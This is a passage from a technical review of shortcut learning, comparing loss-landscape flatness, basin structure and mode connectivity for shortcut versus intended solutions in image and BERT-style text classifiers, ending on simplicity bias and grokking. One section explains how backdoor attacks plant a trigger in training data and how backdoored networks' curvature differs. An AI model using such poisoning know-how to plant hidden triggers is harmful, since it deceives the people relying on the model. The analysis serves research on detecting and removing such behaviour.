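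| ReClor | Overlap | 0.55 | 0.52 |

Totals can only be compared within a dataset, because the datasets differ in size. RACE had 3,000 examples with four options each, so guessing would take 2 bits per answer, or 6,000 bits in total. BERT took only 520 bits with the associated word and 4,160 with overlap.

The preferred shortcut had the shortest description in seven of the eight comparisons. The exception was RoBERTa on SQuAD, which preferred position when both shortcuts worked, even though the description for word matching was about 490 bits shorter. The standard deviations across runs were 170 and 230 bits, so the gap is fairly clear. Shinoda and colleagues suggest that RoBERTa is better than BERT at learning word matching. That may explain the shorter description, but not the preference for position. A model evidently does not always prefer the shortcut that is easier to learn, so flatness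 could track ease of learning without tracking preference, or the reverse.

In another experiment, Shinoda and colleagues ranked the shortcuts without using the landscape. They varied the share of BERT's training examples that contradicted a shortcut, to find where BERT did equally well on examples the shortcut could solve and examples it couldn't. That share was 70% for position, 80% for the associated word and 90% for overlap. For word and type matching, the examples the shortcut could solve stayed easier at almost every share.

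### A white patch on even digits

Adnan, Ioannou and colleagues (2022), in *Monitoring Shortcut Learning using Mutual Information*, trained networks to sort MNIST's handwritten digits into odd and even. In one version of the training data, they put a small white patch in a corner of every even digit, so a network could get every answer right by checking for the patch. They trained another network on the ordinary digits.

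They mainly studied mutual information, a measure of how much a network's internal representation retains about its input. With the patch, it rose at first and then fell sharply, as if the network had begun discarding most of the image. After that, the network's loss on clean digits rose. A map of which pixels influenced the answer confirmed that the network was relying mainly on the patch.

Adnan and colleagues also plotted the loss along the straight line from each network's starting weights to its final weights. The loss was "surprisingly flat" around the solution trained with the patch and shaped like a valley around the other. The network trained with the patch also stayed closer to that line during training. They did not measure curvature and left its relation to shortcuts for future work.

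This is weak evidence about flatness because the line covers only one direction and always runs from 0 at the start to 1 at the solution, however far apart they are. If two networks had the same curvature per unit of distance but one had moved half as far, its plot would look four times as flat. A network that only has to detect a white patch might well move less far.

### Is any of these a comparison with the intended solution?

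Nothing in the diagonal set makes one cue the intended one. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) describes choosing the right cue from diagonal data alone as conceptually unsolvable. If the designers wanted to sort objects by colour, the flat colour solution would be the intended one and the orientation solution would be a complicated, unintended one, but the plots would be the same. Scimeca and colleagues therefore compared easy cues with hard ones.

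Shinoda and colleagues compared shortcuts only with other shortcuts. They did not plot the loss around a model that answers by understanding the passage, so their plots cannot show whether such a solution is sharper than the position shortcut. It may be sharper, since understanding a passage is harder than looking at its first sentence, but that is an extrapolation.

Adnan and colleagues do have something close to an intended solution, the network trained on ordinary digits. But they changed the training data along with the solution, and changing the data is enough to change the landscape. In the earlier model of cows and grass, the loss with grass in every photograph is (w₁ + w₂ − 1)², which has a Hessian trace of 4. Without grass it is (w₁ − 1)², which has a trace of 2. The intended solution (1, 0) has zero loss on both datasets, so the same network becomes twice as sharp when the shortcut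 is added to the data. The shift in this example is in the opposite direction from the one in Adnan and colleagues' plot, but a shift caused by the data can't show which cue the network uses, whichever direction it goes.

Research on backdoors has the same difficulty but reaches the opposite result. In a backdoor attack, someone adds a trigger, such as a small pattern, to some training images and labels them all as one class, so that the trained network gives that label whenever it sees the trigger. *Fisher Information guided Purification against Backdoor Attacks* (2024) found that networks backdoored by four different attacks had a larger top Hessian eigenvalue and a larger Hessian trace than clean networks. The paper attributes this to the backdoored networks having to fit two kinds of data at once. An ordinary shortcut does not require this, and it typically replaces the normal rule, whereas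 a trigger adds to it.

*BackdoorBench* (2024), a large comparison of backdoor attacks, shows that the loss landscape around a trained-in shortcut can be flat or sharp, depending on the shortcut and on the images used to compute the loss. On clean images, most backdoored networks sat at fairly flat points. On images with the trigger, the landscape was even flatter for some attacks that add the same trigger to every image, but it could be very sharp for attacks that tailor the trigger to each image and for BadNets, which uses a fixed trigger.

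### Were the slices comparable?

Even as comparisons between cues, the plots leave out details that could change their appearance.

| | Scimeca and colleagues | Shinoda and colleagues | Adnan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solutions | One per image cue | One per text shortcut | With and without the patch |
| Same data for the loss? | Yes | Yes, within a dataset | No |
| Direction | Random plane | Random plane | Line from start to solution |
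| Filter normalisation | Not stated | Not stated | Does not apply |
| Number of random draws | Not stated | Not stated | None |
| Loss at the solution | Not reported | Apparently unequal | Not reported |
| Curvature figures | Yes, for images and faces | None | None |

Scimeca et al. and Shinoda et al. both follow the standard method for random slices, so they probably used filter normalisation, its best-known feature, but neither paper confirms this. The appendix on curvature uses steps of a fixed absolute length, so its figures depend on the scale of the weights.

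The number of draws matters because one slice through a network with a few very steep directions can be far from the average. The curvature estimate is less affected by this because it uses 100 random steps. Close to a minimum, its standard error is at most about 14% of the mean, however unevenly the curvature is spread. Unlucky draws are therefore a less likely explanation for the odd result for gender, unless the gap was small.

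Unequal loss at the centre is probably the most serious problem, because high confidence alone can make a cross-entropy minimum look flat. For two classes, labelled y = 1 and y = −1, a network with output z has the cross-entropy loss ln(1 + e^(−yz)). *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability* (2021) explains what happens to its curvature late in training. The Hessian is approximately the average over the training examples of

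p(1 − p) · ∇z∇zᵀ,

where p is the probability the network gives to the correct answer and ∇z is the gradient of its output with respect to the weights. As the margin yz grows, p approaches 1 and the factor p(1 − p) approaches 0. The gradients tend to grow during training, but the factor shrinks enough at the end for the largest eigenvalue to fall.

With p = 0.99, the loss is about 0.01 and the factor about 0.0099. With p = 0.999, both are about a tenth as large. If the gradients stay the same, training a network until its loss is ten times lower makes it about ten times as flat, even if it still uses the same cue. *Flatness is a False Friend* (2020) similarly predicts that, for feed-forward networks in general, the trace and the largest eigenvalue both shrink as the training loss falls.

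An easy cue lets a network reach high confidence sooner. If the colour and orientation networks trained for the same number of epochs, the colour network would probably have larger margins, which would be enough to make it look flatter. The same applies to the question-answering models, whose preferred shortcuts were in "deeper" as well as flatter regions. "Deeper" suggests a lower loss at the centre, which would be enough to make cross-entropy flatter there. The flatness would then arise because the cue is easy to learn and makes the network confident, and the shape of the landscape would not explain why networks prefer the cue.

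### A fairer comparison

A decisive experiment would compare networks that use the shortcut with networks that use the intended feature, measuring loss throughout on one training set that either cue solves. Researchers could first train the networks on labels that force the choice of cue, as Scimeca and colleagues did, and then continue training all of them on the shared set. They would then have to check on off-diagonal data that each network still used its original cue. Or they could train many networks on the same data, as McCoy and colleagues did with 100 copies of BERT, and sort them by behaviour.

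All the networks should then have the same training loss, and ideally similar margins. Stopping every run at the same loss is a simple start. *Conflicting Biases at the Edge of Stability* (2025) trains networks until the loss reaches 0.01 and finds that the final sharpness still varies with the learning rate, in a way that depends on the loss function (cross-entropy or squared error). The two kinds of network therefore also need the same loss function, optimiser, learning rate, batch size and weight decay.

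Researchers can control for confidence more directly by measuring adaptive sharpness on normalised class scores, as *Normalization Layers Are All That Sharpness-Aware Minimization Needs* (2023) does.

Comparisons of flatness should use measured values instead of judgements by eye. *Muon Operates Beyond the Edge of Stability* (2026) reports adaptive sharpness alongside raw Hessian sharpness to compare networks from different optimisers. *How Far Can Sharpness and Complexity Jointly Explain Generalization?* (2026) uses four measures, all adjusted for the size of the weights. Two are the trace and largest eigenvalue at the solution, and the other two are finite-step versions of these. It finds that the two types can differ substantially in how well they explain generalisation, so a comparison of cues should report both.

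The researchers would need to repeat this from many starting points and report the spread. Readers could then compare the difference between networks that use different cues with the difference between networks that use the same cue. None of the three studies reports this spread for its plots.

They would also need more than one pair of cues. In most tests of shortcuts, the shortcut is the easier cue, so a flatter shortcut solution could mean that shortcut solutions are flatter in general, or only that solutions using easier cues are. Including tasks where the intended feature is the easier cue would help separate these explanations. Any difference in flatness probably comes from a property of the cues, such as their complexity or how strongly they appear in the input.

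### Work since 2022

Between 2024 and 2026, nobody appears to have published a replication of these flatness comparisons, with or without the missing controls. Recent theory has mostly studied how training finds shortcuts, without comparing the flatness of the resulting solutions. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) analyses a two-layer ReLU network that could learn either a simple linear shortcut or the exclusive-or of two inputs, which is true when exactly one of them is true. The shortcut competes with the real feature during training and eventually suppresses it.

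One recent result is indirectly relevant to flatness. Li, Gai and Zhang (2026), in *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*, trained networks on coloured MNIST digits, where colour is the shortcut. The networks learned colour quickly, and the digits became dominant only later. Smaller batches reduced the reliance on colour. Their theory predicts that networks favour the shortcut under full-batch gradient descent and the intended feature under small random batches, but it assumes that the network contains separate parts for each feature.

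This result fits poorly with a common view that small batches lead training towards flat minima and that shortcuts are the flat ones. If both claims were true, smaller batches should have increased the reliance on colour. The experiment doesn't show which claim is wrong, because Li, Gai and Zhang did not compare the sharpness of the two kinds of solution, and small batches do not always lead to flatter minima.

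## Do shortcut and intended solutions lie in separate basins?

Networks that solve one task by different rules often have a loss barrier on the straight line between them, even though curved low-loss paths join them. The main evidence comes from two studies, one of text classifiers and one of image classifiers. In the text study, which basin a network was in predicted its behaviour on diagnostic data much better than its sharpness did. A barrier is only indirect evidence that two networks behave differently, because it can also separate networks that compute the same function.

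### Barrier height and the convexity gap

The height of a barrier, BH(θ_A, θ_B), is the largest rise of the loss on the straight line between two solutions above the interpolation of its end values. This can miss a bump in the middle of the line if the loss first falls on the way in from both ends. Juneja and colleagues therefore defined the convexity gap, which is the largest barrier height between any two points on the line:

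CG(θ_A, θ_B) = max over γ and β of BH(γθ_A + (1 − γ)θ_B, βθ_A + (1 − β)θ_B),

where γ and β run from 0 to 1. Suppose you measure the loss at five points αθ_A + (1 − α)θ_B on each of two lines:

| | α = 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 | Barrier height | Convexity gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Line 1 | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Line 2 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.35 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0 | 0.15 |

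On line 1, the loss at the midpoint is 0.20 above the interpolated value of 0.40, and no shorter stretch of the line rises further above its own interpolated values. On line 2, the loss never exceeds its value at the ends, so the barrier height is zero. But between α = 0.25 and α = 0.75 it climbs from 0.20 to 0.35, which gives a convexity gap of 0.15. Dips like those on line 2 occur in practice. When Juneja and colleagues averaged the weights of two networks that behaved alike, the held-out loss often fell.

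### BERT models that split into clusters

Juneja and colleagues used the 100 copies of BERT that McCoy and colleagues had trained on MNLI. They trained another 100 copies to spot duplicate questions (QQP) and 48 to judge whether a sentence is grammatical (CoLA). All the copies started from the same pretrained weights. For MNLI and QQP, only the order of the examples and the starting weights of the final layer varied.

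For each of the 4,950 pairs among the hundred models, they measured the loss at 11 points along the line between the two models. They used 512 examples from the task's validation set, which is held-out data from the same source as the training data. They then used the convexity gap as the distance between models and split the models into two clusters with spectral clustering, a standard method for grouping items that are close together.

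On MNLI, 12 models formed a cluster of their own. Straight lines within a cluster had small convexity gaps, and lines between clusters had larger ones. These are the average scores, where F1 and the Matthews correlation are alternatives to accuracy that allow for classes of unequal size:

| Task | Test data | Larger cluster | Smaller cluster |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | Validation set (accuracy) | 84.4% | 83.9% |
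| MNLI | HANS, where word overlap misleads (accuracy) | 30.1% | 9.6% |
| QQP | Validation set (F1) | 0.879 | 0.872 |
| QQP | PAWS (F1) | 0.436 | 0.424 |
| CoLA | Validation set (Matthews correlation) | 0.601 | 0.600 |
| CoLA | Sentences from other linguistics papers (Matthews correlation) | 0.537 | 0.576 |

The behavioural gap between clusters is large on HANS and small on PAWS, a diagnostic set of question pairs that use the same words in a different order and may differ in meaning. On CoLA, the smaller cluster was a single model, which did better on the unfamiliar sentences than all 47 others. If basins were unrelated to behaviour, this would happen by chance about one time in 48.

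To test how well the clusters predicted behaviour, Juneja and colleagues computed how much closer each model was to one cluster's centre than to the other's. The absolute correlation between this difference and accuracy on HANS was 0.674, so a linear fit accounts for about 45% of the variation between models. For sharpness, they report a correlation of only 0.242, which accounts for about 6%. On QQP, the correlation between cluster position and the PAWS score was 0.642. When they repeated the MNLI analysis with training loss instead of validation loss, the correlation was 0.695.

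They made this comparison partly to rule out the idea that barriers appear simply because word-overlap models sit in sharper minima. Their sharpness measure was the largest relative rise in loss when each weight θᵢ could move by up to 0.00001 × (|θᵢ| + 1). Another measure or step size might have predicted better, though sharpness has had mixed results elsewhere too. The clusters also have an advantage in this comparison, because a model's cluster position depends on its lines to 99 other models, while its sharpness depends on that model alone.

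Juneja and colleagues also plotted the loss on planes through three models. When all three did well on HANS, or all three did badly, the loss rose only a little in the middle of the triangle. When the plane contained both kinds, a large barrier separated them. The small rise in the middle shows that models can have low loss along every edge of the triangle but not at every weighted average, which is why their definition of a basin covers all the averages.

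The larger MNLI cluster does not represent the intended solution. Its models averaged 30.1% on HANS examples where guessing scores 50%, so most of them still relied heavily on word overlap. They also tended to follow a more sophisticated shortcut, the constituent rule, under which a sentence implies every complete clause inside it. This rule fails on "If the judge slept, the actor left", which does not imply "The judge slept". Juneja and colleagues describe the larger cluster as aware of syntax and the smaller one as treating a sentence as an unordered bag of words.

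### Do the clusters reflect rules or something else?

The clusters might separate better models from worse ones, regardless of which rule each model follows. Cluster position correlated more strongly with ordinary validation performance (0.737 on MNLI and 0.859 on QQP) than with performance on the diagnostic sets. Part of this correlation may be an artefact, because Juneja and colleagues used the same validation sets to measure performance and convexity gaps.

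They reply that the MNLI clusters separate more cleanly on HANS. Every model in the smaller cluster was at least 1.3 standard deviations below the larger cluster's average on HANS, compared with 1.0 on the validation set. But on QQP, the best model in the smaller cluster was 5 standard deviations below the larger cluster's average on ordinary questions and only 0.6 below on PAWS. They acknowledge that word order may not be the right description of how the QQP clusters differ.

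The distance between models' weights is another possible explanation, since models that end up far apart might both behave differently and have barriers between them. When Juneja and colleagues clustered the models by this distance, without measuring any loss, the correlation was 0.600 for HANS, a little lower than with the convexity gap, and 0.852 for PAWS, clearly higher than with the gap. They think the landscape causes the distances, and point out that distance and convexity gap are related differently within clusters than between them. This does not settle which one matters for behaviour.

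The pattern also depends on the model. RoBERTa, which was pretrained longer than BERT, had barriers of similar size but no clear clusters, and it scored much higher on HANS. Across versions of BERT, barriers shrank as the models grew. Straight paths between models generally crossed a barrier in the smallest version, but in the largest there were no barriers even between the five best and five worst models on HANS. If those models still followed different rules, they would be real networks that behave differently within one linear basin.

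Training the final layer alone before the rest of the network also removed most of BERT's convexity gaps, but it changed the spread of HANS scores only slightly. Much of the variation in behaviour can therefore probably arise without loss barriers.

### Do training runs get trapped?

To check whether models in the word-overlap cluster just needed more training, Juneja and colleagues compared the QQP models after 15,000 steps, 25,000 steps and the full 34,110. Some models near the edge of the smaller cluster drifted towards the larger one, but models near the middle of either cluster moved closer to its centre. They conclude that the basins trap training runs, and that researchers may be able to predict a model's final rule early.

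The standard BERT training script also reduces the learning rate towards zero, so late in training a model cannot move far, whatever the landscape looks like. Restarting with a larger learning rate would be a stricter test. Still, the idea that a model settles into a basin early fits a broader pattern. According to *On Convexity and Linear Mode Connectivity in Neural Networks*, networks that share the early part of their training often end in solutions joined by a straight low-loss line.

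Copies of BERT fine-tuned from the same pretrained weights can end in different basins. *What is being transferred in transfer learning?* had found that image classifiers with a common pretrained start end in one basin. Juneja and colleagues suggest that grammar might explain the difference, because a sentence's structure affects its whole meaning, whereas an image classifier can often rely on local textures.

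### Image classifiers with an added cue

In *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity*, Lubana, Bigelow and colleagues (2023) studied image classifiers with a cue they could control. They first defined what it means for two networks to use the same mechanism. They assumed that independent factors, such as shape and background, generate each image. An intervention changes one factor and leaves the rest alone, for instance by giving every object a random background. A network is invariant to an intervention if its average loss stays the same on the altered images.

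Let I(θ) be the set of interventions to which the network with parameters θ is invariant. Two networks are mechanistically similar if

I(θ₁) = I(θ₂).

In the model of cows and grass, the intended solution (1, 0) is invariant to changes in grass but not in shape. The shortcut (0, 1) is invariant to changes in shape but not in grass, so the two solutions are mechanistically dissimilar. Lubana and colleagues prove that a network invariant to two interventions separately is also invariant to both together, so researchers can test one factor at a time.

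The definition doesn't account for how much a network relies on each factor. Networks with the settings (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9) both respond to shape and grass, so they count as similar, although one relies mostly on shape and the other mostly on grass.

For their main experiments, they added a box of 3 by 3 pixels to each CIFAR-10 image, at a position that depended on the label. In a CIFAR-100 version, the box's colour gave the first digit of the label and its position gave the second. In a third dataset, Dominoes, they joined each CIFAR-10 image to a picture of clothing whose type corresponded to the label. They tested the networks on images with the cue (the box or clothing picture), without it, with a random cue, and with the cue kept but the underlying image replaced.

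ResNet-18 networks trained with the box lost much of their accuracy when the box was placed at random. Networks trained without it were equally accurate wherever it was, so they could also correctly classify the training images that contained it. Lubana and colleagues could not find straight paths of low loss between the two kinds of network, but they easily found quadratic ones, as Scimeca and colleagues had between solutions for different cues.

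A curved low-loss path between two networks is weak evidence that they use the same mechanism. Lubana and colleagues use earlier theory to show that, with enough spare neurons, a continuous low-loss path always exists between two solutions, whatever they rely on. *Functional Equivalence in Attention* (2026) likewise describes independently trained solutions as rarely isolated. Low loss along the curve also doesn't mean that behaviour stays the same. Lubana and colleagues found low-loss curves on images with the box, but the loss along them did not stay low on altered images. When Juneja and colleagues joined a word-overlap model to one that did better on HANS, the MNLI loss stayed nearly constant along the curve, but the HANS loss rose to a peak partway.

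### The conjecture and its converse

Lubana and colleagues conjecture that two networks that minimise the loss on a dataset must be mechanistically dissimilar if no barrier-free straight line can join them, even after allowing for symmetries of the architecture. A symmetry here is a change to the weights that leaves the network's outputs unchanged.

The converse would be that mechanistically dissimilar networks always have a barrier between them. Lubana and colleagues found this pattern in their experiments but do not claim that it always holds. They note that the average of any two solutions to a system of linear equations is also a solution, whatever inputs the two rely on, as in the model of cows and grass. They call such exceptions primarily theoretical, and suggest that a straight line can join two mechanisms without a barrier only if the mechanisms are about equally complex.

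If the conjecture is right, a barrier that no symmetry removes is evidence that two networks work differently, but the absence of a barrier is not evidence that they work alike.

The conjecture is hard to refute. If two networks responded alike to every chosen intervention but still had a barrier between them, they might differ on some untested factor, or an untried symmetry might remove the barrier. The RoBERTa models, for example, had barriers about as large as BERT's but did not split into clear behavioural groups. If the conjecture is right, these models must differ in some other way or be out of alignment.

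### Fine-tuning across a barrier

One way to remove a shortcut is to fine-tune the network on clean data that lacks the cue. Lubana and colleagues found that this often fails. After fine-tuning with a small or medium learning rate, the network usually had no loss barrier between its old and new weights and still relied on the box cue. With a large learning rate, there was a barrier and the network ignored the box. When every training image had contained a correct box, a barrier appeared even with a small learning rate, because the network had learned nothing else it could use on clean images.

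This matches both the conjecture and its converse. But a large learning rate also moves the weights further, so distance complicates this result as much as it did the BERT clusters.

They then designed a method, connectivity-based fine-tuning, that deliberately creates a barrier. It minimises the sum of three terms:

- The ordinary cross-entropy loss on clean images.
- The average of |1 − L|, where L is the loss on images with the cue at a random point on the line between the new weights and the old ones. This pushes the loss between them up to about 1.
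- The squared distance between the network's average internal representation of each class with and without the cue, averaged over classes. This encourages the network to ignore the cue.

They tested it on ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-10 with the box in 60% of images, and used 2,500 clean images for fine-tuning. The table gives average accuracy over three runs. In the last column, the correct answer is the label that goes with the box, so a network that ignores the box should score about 10%.

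| Fine-tuning method | No cue | Correct cue | Random cue | Cue kept, image replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, medium learning rate | 75.7% | 98.4% | 23.6% | 83.4% |
| Ordinary, small learning rate | 75.8% | 98.7% | 17.5% | 90.1% |
| Last layer only | 71.6% | 95.1% | 36.3% | 57.1% |
| Last layer, then all layers | 70.6% | 88.1% | 21.0% | 70.7% |
| Connectivity-based | 74.1% | 71.5% | 73.4% | 8.75% |
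| Connectivity-based, no barrier term | 75.8% | 93% | 69.3% | 24.4% |

With the cue randomised, accuracy was 23.6% after ordinary fine-tuning at a medium learning rate and 73.4% with the new method, almost as high as with no cue. Ordinary fine-tuning scored 75.7% on clean images, so testing on those images alone would not have revealed the problem.

Lubana and colleagues take the method's success as support for the conjecture, but the last row of the table weakens that support. Without the barrier term, accuracy with a random cue was still 69.3%, about the same as the 68.8% without the third term, so either term alone gave most of the improvement on this measure. But the network followed the box more often when the image changed if the barrier term was left out. The barrier term mattered more on CIFAR-100, again with the cue in 60% of images, where accuracy with a random cue was 36.4% with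 the full method, 17.5% without the barrier term and 36.5% without the third term.

### Could the barrier come from the order of the neurons?

The main objection to reading behaviour from barriers is that reordering the neurons in a layer, together with their incoming and outgoing weights, leaves the network's function unchanged but moves its parameters. Take a network with two neurons,

f(x) = relu(ax) + relu(bx),

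and one training example, x = 1 with label 1. The settings (a, b) = (1, −1) and (−1, 1) both compute the absolute value of x, with the neurons in opposite order. At the midpoint, (0, 0), the output is 0 and the squared error is 1. Swapping the neurons of one network makes the two settings identical, so the barrier vanishes.

A single layer of 512 neurons has more than 10¹¹⁶⁶ possible orders, and there is no reason to expect two networks with different random starts to end up with the same one. Entezari and colleagues proposed in 2021 that a straight low-loss line joins any two solutions that stochastic gradient descent finds, once their neurons are reordered to match. Ainsworth and colleagues developed methods in 2022 for finding a suitable order, and their results on image classifiers supported the idea. If the proposal held for all such solutions, shortcut and intended solutions would also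 share a linear basin after reordering.

Lubana and colleagues argue that the earlier tests seldom compared networks that used different mechanisms, because standard training on one dataset tends to produce networks that prefer the same simple cues. To check their own pairs, they used one of Ainsworth and colleagues' methods, which works layer by layer, matching neurons that respond similarly to the same images. The barriers remained between networks that used the box and networks that ignored it.

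Juneja and colleagues used Ainsworth and colleagues' methods to align the neurons within each of BERT's attention heads, the parts that combine information from different words. The best match they found left every neuron where it was, as you might expect, since all the models started from the same pretrained weights. Neither study's check is conclusive, because finding the best order is computationally intractable in general and both used approximate methods. Juneja and colleagues acknowledge that they may have missed an order that works.

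A small example shows why reordering sometimes cannot help. Suppose a network with two inputs computes

f(x₁, x₂) = relu(u·x) + relu(v·x),

where u and v are the two neurons' weights. The training inputs are (1, 1) and (1, −1), both with label 1, and (0, 0) with label 0. A network can solve this using the simple cue x₁, with u = (1, 0) and v = (0, 0). It can also use the size of x₂ regardless of sign, which takes both neurons, with u = (0, 1) and v = (0, −1). Halfway between the two solutions, the output for (1, −1) is 0.5 instead of 1, and the average squared error is about 0.083. If you swap the neurons of either network, the output for (1, 1) becomes 0.5 instead, and the barrier is just as high.

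Lubana and colleagues prove a more general version for networks with one hidden layer of relu neurons. As the weights move along a straight line, each neuron's output either changes steadily or bends upwards where the neuron switches on or off. No downward bends cancel the upward ones, so the network's output can stay constant only if no neuron switches on or off for any training example. A straight line of zero loss therefore requires both networks to have the same neurons active on the same examples. They argue that this is impossible when the cues differ in complexity, however the neurons are ordered. The argument supports the converse only for cues of unequal complexity in small networks.

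### Wider symmetries in transformers

Reordering is only one symmetry of transformers, the family of networks that includes BERT. Theus, Cabodi and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers*, describe several others:

- A network can have its attention heads in any order, or split one head into two weighted copies that add up to the original.
- Within a head, only the product W_Q W_Kᵀ of the query and key weights affects where the head attends. You can multiply W_Q by any invertible matrix M and W_K by (M⁻¹)ᵀ, and the product stays the same.
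- The residual stream is the list of numbers that each layer reads and adds to. You can rotate the whole stream if you also rotate the weights that read from it and write to it. This works exactly with one common kind of normalisation, and other versions can be rewritten in that form.

Theus and colleagues found that loss barriers between transformers often remained when they only reordered neurons. When they used the wider set of symmetries, they found straight lines with low or zero barriers between independently trained models, for both vision transformers and GPT-2. *Optimizer-Induced Mode Connectivity* (2026) describes the same general pattern, in which straight-line connectivity typically fails for the raw weights but often appears once researchers account for symmetries.

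One of their methods starts from matched weights and then trains the alignment to lower the loss. They also tried "soft" alignments, which mix neurons instead of pairing them one to one and only approximately preserve the network's function. Exact alignments are better evidence about basins, because if an alignment changes what a network computes, a low-loss line to the altered network does not show that the original was in the same basin.

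These results weaken any inference from a barrier measured before alignment between two transformers trained separately from scratch. They fit the conjecture, because networks that use similar mechanisms should connect once aligned. A direct test of the conjecture would apply the same alignments to transformers that rely on different cues.

Rotations of the residual stream are less of a problem for the BERT clusters. Juneja and colleagues did not test for them, but a brief fine-tuning run from shared weights seems unlikely to rotate the stream much. Lubana and colleagues argued that symmetries other than reordering hardly matter for networks that gradient descent finds, since training with weight decay avoids most rescaled copies. This argument is reasonable for their image classifiers but less convincing for transformers, because rotating the weights does not change their size, so weight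 decay does not favour one rotated copy over another.

### Which side holds the intended solution?

A barrier means that averaging two networks' weights gives a worse network. If the barrier remains after a thorough search over symmetries, the two networks probably process the training examples differently. The barrier cannot show which network uses the intended feature, because swapping θ_A and θ_B leaves the barrier height and the convexity gap unchanged.

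Cluster size doesn't identify the intended solution either. On MNLI and QQP, the larger cluster did better on the diagnostic set, but on CoLA the single outlier did. Juneja and colleagues could describe what the clusters had learned only because they had diagnostic sets such as HANS and PAWS.

Crossing a barrier away from a known shortcut can also lead to another unintended solution. When Lubana and colleagues left the third term out of their fine-tuning method, some networks learned to treat the cue as evidence against the correct label. In one Dominoes experiment, where the cue was a clothing picture in 80% of the original training images, accuracy was 71.3% without the picture and 20.1% with the correct one.

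## Why is the flatter solution sometimes the intended one and sometimes the shortcut?

One proposed answer is that simpler solutions are flatter. If simple functions take up more of parameter space than complex ones, the low-loss region around a simple solution should be wider. The intended solution would then be flatter only when it is simpler than the shortcut. A general rule is usually simpler than a list of memorised answers, so the rule should be flatter. Detecting an object's colour is simpler than judging its orientation, so if orientation is the intended cue, the colour shortcut should be flatter. This would explain why Huang and colleagues found sharp minima in poisoned networks while Scimeca and colleagues found flat minima in networks that relied on colour.

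There is good evidence that simple functions take up more of parameter space. There is weaker evidence that this makes their minima less curved, or that training finds them for this reason.

### How often random weights give a simple function

Suppose you choose a network's parameters at random, and let P(f) be the probability that the resulting network computes the function f. Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, apply a general bound from information theory:

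P(f) ≤ 2^(−aK(f) + b).

Here K(f) is an estimate of f's Kolmogorov complexity in bits, and the constants a and b depend on the architecture but not on f.

If a = 1 and b = 0, a function with a complexity of 20 bits can have a probability of up to about one in a million, and a 30-bit function up to about one in a billion. A shortcut that takes 20 bits can therefore be about 1,000 times as common among random networks as an intended rule that takes 30. If the intended rule takes 20 bits and the shortcut takes 30, the intended rule can be the more common one by the same factor.

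The bound is an upper limit, so complex functions must be rare, but simple ones can be rare too. *Neural networks are a priori biased towards Boolean functions with low entropy* (2019) adds that the bound does not explain why networks favour some functions over others, and shows only that any such bias should be towards simple ones.

Valle Pérez and colleagues therefore measured the bias in a small network with seven binary inputs and one binary output. The inputs have 128 combinations, so there are 2¹²⁸, or about 3 × 10³⁸, possible functions. If all were equally likely, ten billion random networks would almost certainly compute ten billion different functions. Instead, some functions kept recurring, and the common ones had low Lempel–Ziv complexity, meaning that their strings of outputs compress well. The r-th most common function had a probability of about 1/(88.7r), or 1.1% for the most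 common. Extrapolating this formula to all the functions gives probabilities spanning 39 orders of magnitude.

They also estimated the chance that random parameters would fit the labels of 10,000 images. This chance fell by many orders of magnitude as they replaced more of the true labels with random ones. Functions that fit the true labels therefore take up far more of the parameter space than functions that fit random labels.

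Random networks may compute complex functions more often than simple ones even if each simple function is much more likely than each complex one, because the number of functions roughly doubles with each extra bit of complexity. If each extra bit also halves a function's probability, the two effects cancel. If the bias is half as strong (a = 0.5), 40-bit functions are about a million times as numerous as 20-bit ones but each is only about 1,000 times less likely, so random networks would compute 40-bit functions about 1,000 times as often.

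Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2023), in *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?*, tested whether the strength of the bias towards simple functions matters for generalisation. They used networks whose bias weakens as the random starting weights get larger. Random networks with small weights were spread almost evenly across levels of complexity, while most of those with weights eight times as large computed complex functions. Even with the larger weights, the simplest functions were still about 10²⁵ times as likely as the average one. They then trained both kinds of network on 64 of the 128 possible inputs and tested them on the rest. The networks with the weaker bias did significantly worse when the target function was simple, and both did badly when it was very complex.

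These facts are about randomly sampled parameters, but training does not sample parameters at random. In the seven-input network, Valle Pérez and colleagues found that two training methods reached particular functions about as often as random sampling would if only networks with no training errors were kept. They say this needs much more work, and a result from such a small network cannot settle whether the same is true of large ones.

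### When the simplest cue is the wrong one

A bias towards simplicity helps if the intended rule is the simplest one that fits the data, but hurts if a shortcut is simpler. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, give the example of telling white swans from bears. Colour works for everything except polar bears, and needs a simpler decision boundary than shape. They measure a cue's simplicity by the fewest straight pieces a boundary needs to get the best possible accuracy from that cue.

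In one of Shah and colleagues' artificial datasets, every example is a list of 50 numbers. A single cut on the first number separates the two classes. On each of the other 49, the classes alternate across five bands, so separating them takes four cuts. Any one of the 50 numbers is enough to get every label right. When the researchers shuffled the first number between examples, their trained networks did no better than guessing, but shuffling the other 49 made almost no difference.

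The same thing happened with images. When handwritten 0s were joined to photographs of cars and handwritten 1s to photographs of trucks, the networks relied on the digit and ignored the vehicle.

Networks can rely on the simplest cue even when it predicts the label less well than other cues. Shah and colleagues made the first number uninformative for 10% of examples, so using it alone could give at most 95% accuracy, while any of the other numbers alone could give 100%. The networks still relied on the first number, so simplicity bias can reduce in-distribution accuracy too. Two common remedies, combining several networks and training on deliberately altered inputs, can fail to correct it.

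A boundary based only on the first number passes closer to the training examples than one that uses all 50. Huang and colleagues linked such narrow margins to sharp minima, so the simplest solution here may not be the flattest. Shah and colleagues' experiments show which cue networks learn, but not how curved the loss is around each solution.

### Grokking

In grokking, a network ends up with the intended rule, but only after a long delay. The standard task is modular addition, in which a network adds two numbers, divides by a prime and gives the remainder. With the prime 97, 50 + 60 gives 13. Power and colleagues discovered in 2021 that a network can memorise all its training pairs while remaining near chance on the rest, then start getting the rest right much later. Unlike a shortcut, the memorised solution fails on ordinary held-out data, but grokking still provides two very different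 solutions to the same task.

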